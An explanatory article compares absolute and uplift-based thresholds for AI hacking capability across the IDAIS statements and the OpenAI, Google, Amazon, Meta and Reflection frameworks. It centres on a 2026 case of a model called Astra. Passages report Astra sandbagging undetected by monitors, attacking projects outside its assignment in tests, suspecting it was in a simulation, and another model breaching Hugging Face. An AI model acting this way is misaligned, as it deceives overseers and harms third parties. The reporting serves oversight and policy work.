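# Absolute versus relative-uplift thresholds for AI cyber capability red lines

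## What a cyber capability threshold is, and the two ways to set one

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability in an AI system that triggers a required response, such as further testing, tighter safeguards, a delayed release, or a ban. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in late 2023, and researchers and campaigners have since proposed their own. The worry is that a model that can find software flaws for maintainers can find the same flaws for attackers. There are two basic ways to set a threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, regardless of what anyone else can do. A relative threshold is an amount of uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the AI system than with a stated alternative.

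IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was an early attempt to set a hard limit. One of its five limits would rule out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The statement came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

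That wording names a capability but gives no test for it. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have to decide for itself how large a loss is serious, whether a system still counts as autonomous when a person picks the target, how well defended the target is, and how many tries the system gets. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The signatories knew about this gap and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was any real risk of crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers. Their limit on weapons of mass destruction is relative, since it forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons, but the statement doesn't specify the baseline for that increase. The statement thus already used both the absolute and the relative approach in 2024, without numbers for either.

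In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples but endorse no particular line. One example is an agent that can carry out a whole attack on hardened critical infrastructure by itself. Another is finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The zero-day example at least gives a standard to measure against, the speed of the defenders, but that standard changes. If defenders patch faster, a more capable attacker can stay below the red line.

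The Future Society then gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025, at a session of the Athens Roundtable, partly to explore how red lines could become measurable. The resulting report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists uplift in planning and executing cyberattacks among the unacceptable risks. But the two cyber red lines that participants discussed concern hidden communication between models and models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure, and neither involves a measure of hacking skill. Uplift studies, in which testers compare people working alone with people working with AI, could measure cyber uplift, but participants recommended them for manipulation. Many participants also warned that red lines could turn out "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification.

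*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says a red line should be exact enough that someone can test whether a system will cross it. In practice this may mean marking one boundary for plainly acceptable behaviour and another for plainly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which gives "No breaking into computer systems" as an example, adds that a good line should apply consistently across places and times. Consistency over time is hard to achieve with relative thresholds, because a model's margin over the tools of the day can change from one year to the next even if the model stays the same.

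### Red lines and triggers

Most existing thresholds are milder than a red line. Reaching the threshold triggers a requirement for extra safeguards or reviews, and the developer may continue once those are in place.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024) keeps the red lines set in Beijing and adds separate "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability which suggest that a model may be close to a red line or over it. A model below the early-warning level needs only limited testing. Above it, the developer should submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment. Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety research makes a similar distinction. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets a "Yellow Line"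 as an early warning ahead of the red one, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applies both lines to actual models. None of the models it tested crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

Company frameworks mostly work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. First, the developer asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the developer then asks whether the model with safeguards is fit to deploy or train further, so a model can cross the first threshold and still be released to the public.

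A red line needs to be set more precisely than a trigger. If a trigger is set slightly too low, the company does some extra testing. But a red line set too low bans a model that might have done no harm, and one set too high doesn't prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

Both kinds of threshold are usually based on capability, although other quantities are possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability with the computing power used in training, the estimated probability and size of the harm, and specified harmful outcomes. Companies have mostly chosen capability because it tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk itself. The drawback is that a capability is only a source of risk, so a skill that is manageable where defences are good may be intolerable where they are poor.

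### Where the scores come from

Testing a capability requires a way to score it. The simplest is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, in which designers leave a weakness in a program or website and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Whoever retrieves the flag has solved the puzzle, so scoring takes no judgement and the result is the number of puzzles solved. Some company thresholds use CTFs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Meta's framework, which treats reliably solving complex CTFs at a professional level as one of the abilities behind an automated break-in at a well-protected company. Once models solve nearly every puzzle in a set, the test is saturated and can no longer show which of two strong models is better.

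A cyber range comes closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps, such as getting into one computer, finding a password there and using it to reach a second computer, until it reaches a goal such as a protected database. The score can be the number of steps completed or the share of attempts that reach the end. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants complained of benchmark saturation and welcomed the move towards open-ended tests such as the UK's cyber ranges.

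Results on either instrument depend on the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) that the model may process in a single attempt. A model that stalls at the ninth step of a range on a small budget may well reach the fifteenth on a larger one, since it can try more ideas and recover from more mistakes. A pass mark is therefore incomplete without a stated budget, because a tester could get the same model over it by spending more money.

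### The two bars in symbols

Let S stand for the score on an agreed exercise, with the token budget and the number of attempts fixed beforehand. An absolute threshold fires, meaning that its consequence falls due, when

**S(model) ≥ K**

where K is the pass mark. A relative threshold fires when

**S(attacker with model) − S(attacker with baseline) ≥ d**

where the baseline is whatever the attacker would use in the model's place, and d is the margin that counts as too much. The absolute test puts the model to work by itself. The relative test needs two sets of measurements on attackers of equal skill, so it measures people as well as software, which makes it slower and noisier.

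Suppose a model called Heron faces a cyber range of 20 steps, with K at 12 and d at 5. Working alone, Heron completes 14 steps, which is more than 12, so it crosses the absolute threshold. A skilled team completes 17 steps with Heron and 15 with freely available models. The margin of 2 is well below 5, so Heron does not cross the relative threshold. Both results are correct, because Heron can get most of the way through a network without help, but a skilled team can already get slightly further using freely available models.

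A weaker model can also cross the relative-uplift threshold but not the absolute one. If it completes only 9 steps alone, it stays under the pass mark, yet it may help a beginner go from 2 steps to 9, a gain of 7.

Much of the criticism of existing thresholds is that they leave parts of these two formulas unspecified. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on cyber thresholds, object to qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "material", which leave d without a value, and to frameworks that refer to uplift without a clear baseline. They also object to any yes-or-no cut-off, because language models behave probabilistically. Heron might complete 14 steps on one run and 10 on the next, so a rule has to specify whether the average, the best run or some success rate counts.

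Saturation can make a relative threshold impossible to reach. If attackers with the baseline already complete 17 of the 20 steps, no model can add more than 3, so no model can reach a threshold with d set to 5 on that range.

### Choosing the baseline

A baseline has two parts, the person and the equipment. The person may be a novice or a member of a skilled team. The equipment may be a search engine and existing hacking tools, or it may include AI models that anyone can get. Any of these combinations can be frozen, which means fixed at a date or condition such as the tools of 2023, or rolling, which means updated to whatever is available on the day of the test. Here is Heron again, on the same range and with the same margin of 5:

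| Attacker | Baseline equipment | Steps with baseline | Steps with Heron | Margin | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Tools of 2023 (frozen) | 2 | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| Novice | Free models on the test day (rolling) | 11 | 14 | 3 | No |
| Skilled team | Tools of 2023 (frozen) | 13 | 17 | 4 | No |
| Skilled team | Free models on the test day (rolling) | 15 | 17 | 2 | No |

Heron is the same model in every row, so the choice of baseline largely determines the result. This matters because developers don't all choose the same one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world with only 2023-level technology from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that companies don't consistently specify which they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists a company's own previous model as another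 possible baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds competitors' models. For open-weight releases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the developer's previous release as a slippery slope.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify, for instance by training away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it after release, so each strong release permanently raises a rolling baseline. Open-weight models are themselves compared with this baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a release that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible as adding little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. The paper also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with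 such baselines.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* argues for freezing the baseline. The brief is about biological weapons, but its reasoning also applies to hacking. If testers always compare a new model with the resources of the day, the baseline improves too, so the model's apparent contribution can stay flat or shrink while its absolute ability rises to a dangerous level. The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost", and fixing the baseline year prevents it. In the table, a novice has gone from 2 steps to 14 since 2023, but the rolling comparison counts only 3 of those 12 added steps. By May 2025, two of the Forum's members had frozen their baselines for biology, Anthropic at the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI at the tools of 2021.

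Freezing the baseline works because it makes S(attacker with baseline) a constant, B. The condition then becomes S(attacker with model) ≥ B + d, which is effectively an absolute threshold for a person using the model. For the novice in the table, the threshold is 7 steps, and it stays at 7 whatever anyone releases later.

This rigidity is also the main objection to a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum concedes in its biosafety brief that a fixed year may be too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and it calls the right baseline an open question. In its 2025 survey of company frameworks, the Forum adds that a static standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also describes the opposing concern of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none crosses a threshold on its own.

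Someone also has to measure B. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues predicts that reliable records of attacks carried out without AI will become harder to obtain as attackers use AI in ways outsiders cannot see. Estimating uplift may then require recruiting people and running a new comparison. To measure how a novice would have performed in 2023, a tester has to find a beginner today, hope that the beginner has not already learned much from a chatbot, and prevent them from using current models during the exercise.

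## OpenAI's fixed descriptions, and the first model to meet the highest one

OpenAI's absolute thresholds for hacking are written descriptions of what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

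Neither cyber level has a stated baseline, although other parts of the same document do. The biology level uses a 2021 baseline, and the High level for AI research compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does depend on uplift, and OpenAI's first draft, from 2023, also contained a relative test. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model could count as high-risk under that draft if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure for unknown reasons.

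### The wording, clause by clause

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with a fair amount of protection, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A tester can check whether an operation ran from start to finish without help, but no test can settle how much protection is reasonable or which vulnerabilities matter operationally. OpenAI introduces the two routes with the word "including", so a model could in principle reach High in some other way. The phrase "existing bottlenecks" also brings a comparison into the fixed description, because what holds attackers back depends on the tools they have.

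A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it finds unknown flaws by itself and writes exploits for them (programs or inputs that take advantage of the flaws). The second is that it plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general aim.

| Words in the Critical level | What a tester can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
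| "functional zero-day exploits" | Whether the exploit works, and whether the maintainers already knew of the flaw | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | The severity rating of each flaw | Whether the model must find flaws at every level or only some grave ones |
| "many" | How many systems the model broke into | How many is many |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Whether people use the product, and whether its normal protections were on | How much protection is enough, and whether a web browser is a critical system |
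| "without human intervention" | A log of everything people typed | Whether a correction halfway through counts |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | Whether the attack ran from start to finish | How far it must differ from known attacks |
| "only a high level desired goal" | The text of the instruction | How much detail is too much |

OpenAI could easily close some of these gaps by replacing "many" with a number and defining "hardened" as the current stable release of a listed product in its default settings. "Novel" is harder to define. An attack that puts five known techniques in a new order may look new to one expert and routine to another, and what counts as novel changes as researchers publish more techniques. OpenAI includes the word because it considers novel operations the most serious threat, as they are scarce and hard to predict.

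*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, called the High cyber level vague and the bar for Critical extremely high. It also criticized the High level for depending on "automating" attacks, because a model might boost human hackers enormously before it automates anything.

To judge whether a model meets a description, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a level. It can add "deep dives", such as trials by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence in what the framework calls "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since attackers may later find better ways to use it.

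In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still referred to the revision in the future tense, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged a model Critical, using the 2025 definitions almost word for word, so the model seems to have arrived before the expected update. OpenAI has also written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law, which overlaps with the older document.

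### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI soon extended that model's safeguards to the general-purpose GPT-5.4, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

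By the summer, OpenAI had retired both its internal capture-the-flag set and a second test for High because models had saturated them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The written threshold had stayed the same since 2025, but OpenAI needed harder tests to apply it.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The designation came less than 17 months after the critique that had called the level extremely high.

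### OpenAI's evidence

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This public test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw, the code that fixed it and standard debugging tools, and must turn the flaw into a working exploit. A grading program checks 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI notes that the target is a realistic engine but not a complete browser.

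That score can't distinguish a fairly reliable attacker from a perfect one, because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and a single complete success earns full credit. A model that succeeded on half of its attempts would get full credit on a given flaw about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw in advance, whereas the Critical level requires it to find flaws that nobody has reported.

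Another problem was contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers in its training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol scored 11.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the public set. Astra also wrote far less text than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

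Contamination is not the only possible reason for the fall from 100% to 39%. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, while the public score gives credit for partial progress and takes the best of five attempts, so the two percentages may not be on the same scale. The newer flaws may also be harder. Still, 39% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it has never seen, and Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on the new set.

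The expert-led tests are the most directly relevant to the Critical wording. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the machine), along with their source code and ordinary research tools. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that the browser version it had been given lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers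 and withheld the product names.

### Irregular's outside tests

Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models for hacking ability, examined Astra separately. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, according to the laboratory's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

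| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-days in a common open-source database, in a browser's JavaScript engine and on an up-to-date mobile phone. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular had switched off the content sandbox for the browser challenge, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over a normal installation.

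Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The predictions evidently don't match what models find difficult. The zero in the Elite row is therefore informative mainly because neither model solved any challenge in that tier, and seven challenges is a small sample.

On another suite, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios and averaged 59%, up from 27% for Sol. This is relevant to the second Critical condition, which covers whole attacks. Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

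Irregular's results are compatible with OpenAI's own, since a model may well fail on a hardened system under one company's test conditions and succeed under the other's. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, warns against merging the two sets of results because they come from different targets and test conditions. OpenAI allowed web access, dozens of parallel assistants and runs of more than a day, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access.

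### Would two careful readers agree?

Two experts could disagree about whether Astra is Critical, even with the same evidence. One could argue that it is, because it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, wrote working attacks on both, and did the research without human ideas. Irregular also reported zero-days in databases and phones. This expert could add that test results are a lower bound on capability, so Astra's failures on Elite challenges don't show that it can't solve them.

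The other reading is that Astra does not meet the description, or does not meet it yet. Two hardened systems are not "many", and the outside laboratory saw no success against fully hardened ones. The operating-system attack started from an account on the machine, which a remote attacker would first have to obtain. In the browser test, people noticed that the first target was too weak and sent Astra back to try the real one, which could count as intervention. It is also unclear whether the second condition applies, because neither OpenAI nor Irregular reports how novel the attack strategies were.

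The threshold's wording allows both experts' verdicts, although the first seems closer to its purpose, because a model that can break a current browser and a current kernel in under two days each is clearly near the danger that OpenAI describes. OpenAI's own summary of the threshold is also looser than the threshold itself. Its September post describes Critical as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". "Without a person guiding each step" is an easier test than "without human intervention", and the summary leaves out both "critical" and "all severity levels".

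A numerical cutoff would have narrowed the disagreement, and OpenAI publishes such cutoffs for biology. In one test of virus design, the indicative threshold for Critical is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. The same system card gives no cutoff for hacking. It lists the cyber scores and then OpenAI's conclusion that together they meet the threshold.

In this case the vagueness did little harm, because OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and began to act when it could not rule out Critical. But a company under commercial pressure could have chosen the other reading of the same words and defended it honestly. A model could also hide its ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and conceal it, the company's monitors mostly missed this, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing so covertly. This is a small worry for the September verdict because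 Astra scored high, but it would matter much more for a model that scored just below the threshold.

### What the designation changed

Reaching Critical had practical consequences, but they are hard to separate from those of another event. Shortly before, during a hacking test, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, so the pause was not simply an effect of the threshold.

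OpenAI took other measures because of the finding on Astra itself. From 7 August it encrypted the model's parameters and restricted access to them, stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release and parts of its development, and held back its own largest training run until 28 August.

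OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the designation and less than four weeks after the first warning. The public version has narrower abilities than the one the testers saw. It reviews and repairs code, but usually refuses to write an exploit, even as a demonstration. It completed 2.4% of a set of requests for such exploits, compared with 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced functions first.

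### A red line, or a trigger?

If a model can cross the highest threshold and reach customers two days later, that threshold is a trigger for safeguards rather than a red line. The framework explicitly allows a Critical model to go ahead once the safeguards are good enough.

In a clause that comes closer to a prohibition, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, before the formal designation, some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. In the post that designated Astra, OpenAI then said its safeguards had to prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. If these requirements count as the specification,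 no halt was due, but a strict reader could object that they are only aims, because they set no maximum failure rate. The clause can stop development only for as long as OpenAI itself considers the standard unspecified.

OpenAI's reply to the objection is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a serious case can be made for this. The Critical level is based on what the model can do with its refusals and filters largely disabled, but the harm depends on what an attacker can get out of the guarded product, which may be far less. Banning models at that level would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. On this view, it makes sense to regulate access to the capability rather than ban it.

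The argument holds only if the safeguards work, and the evidence that they do is mixed. On a deliberately hostile set of prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests before the additional filters were applied, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms found no jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

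The risk of the model acting without permission is less settled. In simulated hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. Gooding, who reports these figures, adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour run alongside the model, so some harm can occur before they intervene.

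OpenAI's fixed description triggered the stricter process, but the decision to release Astra depended on a second threshold, "sufficiently", which is vaguer and has no published number. OpenAI's advisory group and leadership judged that Astra met it, based partly on an internal report that the company has published only in summary. None of this proves that the release was wrong.

### The marginal-risk provision

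The safeguards required at a given level can also change, depending on what other companies do. The framework has a provision for the case where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the risk in the world whatever OpenAI does, and so reduces how much good its own safeguards can do. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. OpenAI attaches three conditions:

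- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change in public.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

A rival's release does not change K, so a model is still Critical when S(model) ≥ K, in the notation used earlier. The release can change the safeguards OpenAI applies. If G is the strength of the safeguards OpenAI normally requires and R is the strength of the rival's, OpenAI may choose any level above R and up to G, as long as the first condition holds. This adds a relative test with a rolling baseline to an absolute scheme.

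Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61, if it judged that the extra risk was small. It may well be small, because attackers can already get the capability from the rival. The first condition is therefore easier to satisfy when the rival's safeguards are weaker. An open-weight release would be the extreme case, since users can remove its safeguards, leaving almost nothing to stop harmful requests.

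The third condition prevents a race in which each company undercuts the last, because OpenAI's standard may never drop below the rival's. But it lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of company frameworks in general, arguing that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the start. The requirement to announce the change is probably the strongest protection, because it would at least let outsiders see the standard fall.

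OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra rested on stronger safeguards, not on this provision. But a milder form of the same comparison is part of every decision under the framework. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the factors it must consider include the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions apply to a formal adjustment but not to this routine weighing, so a rival's release could make the "sufficiently" standard easier to meet without any public notice.

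## Company thresholds defined as uplift over what attackers already have

OpenAI's cyber levels have no stated baseline, but Google, Amazon and Meta define their thresholds by uplift. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, puts the cyber threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets it at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets it at a model that could "substantially contribute" to one of several catastrophic attacks. All three companies require safeguards before they release a model that reaches the threshold, so these thresholds are triggers for safeguards rather than red lines.

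In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI rated the cyber risk of Beam, an open-weight model, "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models could already do much the same.

The four developers differ on nearly every part of the comparison:

| Developer | Attacker | Baseline | Frozen or rolling? | Size of uplift | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unspecified | A world without generative AI | Frozen | "Sufficient" for added expected harm "at severe scale" | An internal "governance function" |
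| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Public research and tools, such as internet search | Undated, so apparently rolling | "Material" | Senior leadership |
| Meta | State or non-state, high or low skill | Existing tools without frontier AI | Frozen | Enough to "substantially contribute" to an attack | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reflection | Unspecified | Comparable open-weight models | Rolling | A "material" shift towards attackers, or "material" new threats | Reflection itself |

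### Which attacker, and which attack

Amazon describes its attacker most clearly, as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. To cross Amazon's threshold, a model must enable that person to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and to automate their exploitation. The threshold is a hybrid because the attacker must reach a fixed level of ability, K in the notation used earlier, and the model must contribute materially to reaching it. If the same person could already reach K with free tools, the model would not cross the threshold, however capable it was, whereas under OpenAI's wording the capability alone would be enough.

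Google bases its hacking threshold on expected harm and names no type of attacker, although its threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers only "low to medium resourced actors". Expected harm is the loss from each possible attack multiplied by its probability, added up over all attacks. Suppose 1,000 groups each attempt one large attack a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $1 billion, to $1.5 billion a year.

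This reading makes "sufficient" less vague, because it means enough uplift to produce that much extra harm. A small improvement for thousands of criminals could count as much as a large one for a single team. The harm is hard to estimate, though. A cyber range can help measure the change in success rate, but the number of attackers and the cost of each attack must come from other sources. Google also needs the same estimates for a world without generative AI, which nobody can observe any more.

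Meta also starts from outcomes, and lists three for cybersecurity: cheaper or easier break-ins that cause mass casualties or large financial losses, automated exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. It gives a scenario for each. The zero-day scenario concerns flaws that would take "human expert teams one month or more, on average, to find", which is the closest any of the four developers comes to a number. It is still hard to apply, because after a model finds a flaw, a tester has to estimate how long people would have needed. The direct method would be to give the same software to a fresh team that doesn't know where the flaw is and time how long they take to find it.

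### What replaced "uniquely enable"

Meta's threshold for its top category, Critical, used to be narrower. In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. On a literal reading, a dangerous model could have stayed out of the Critical category if a rival's model would enable the same attack just as well. The lower levels already depended on uplift, so the change matters mostly for the Critical category.

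In the current version, a model is at High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and at Critical if continued development alone could. The "uniquely enable" test remains in only one route to Critical, which applies when deployment would uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. The new break-in scenario also requires only that the victim have security "typical for that class of environment", whereas the old framework specified a well-protected company. Both changes should make more models meet the thresholds.

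Meta also weakened its commitment on what to do if a model reaches Critical. The 2025 text committed the company to "stop development" if it could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence now refers only to a table of measures, which lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta described the new version as "more rigorous", which seems fair for the definition of the threshold but harder to defend for the required response.

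### The baseline can change between the test and the decision

Google measures additional harm against "a baseline without generative AI", according to a footnote that applies to all its misuse thresholds. A rival's new release therefore has no effect on whether a Google model crosses the threshold. Meta similarly considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools could not produce without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

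Both companies define the baseline by a condition rather than a date, so it can include future improvements in ordinary hacking tools. The condition gets harder to apply as AI writes more of the world's software. For example, a vulnerability scanner built with AI help in 2026 may run without any model, but it might not exist if there were no models, so it is unclear whether it belongs in the baseline.

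Google uses the rolling comparison at the next stage, when it judges whether the remaining risk from a model that has crossed the threshold is acceptable. One factor it lists is what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. Google reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may relax its recommended protection against theft of the model on similar grounds. Google therefore uses the frozen baseline to decide whether a model needs the full review, including a safety case, and the rolling baseline to help decide the outcome of that review. OpenAI's framework has a comparable factor. Meta also consults test results from other models when it assesses the remaining risk, but it has no stated rule that the existence of those models makes a release safer.

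Amazon doesn't date its baseline, and "tools" is ambiguous. If the word covers open-weight models, each strong free release raises the baseline. If it covers only tools like internet search, the example given, the baseline hardly moves. The choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example of the fictional model Heron, changing the baseline from old tools to free models cut a novice's gain from 12 steps to 3. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's model Nova Premier against the framework using automated benchmarks, expert attacks and uplift studies. Uplift studies require a choice of baseline, because someone has to decide what the people without the model may use.

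### How the comparison affected Beam's rating

Reflection's Open Safety Framework builds a rolling comparison with other models into its ratings. A Limited rating means that a model causes no "material shift in the offense-defense balance" and no material expansion of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A model is rated Critical only if it would contribute decisively to a severe attack on infrastructure or to a general weakening of defences, and attackers could not have got that contribution from a released open model or from a frontier model without robust safeguards.

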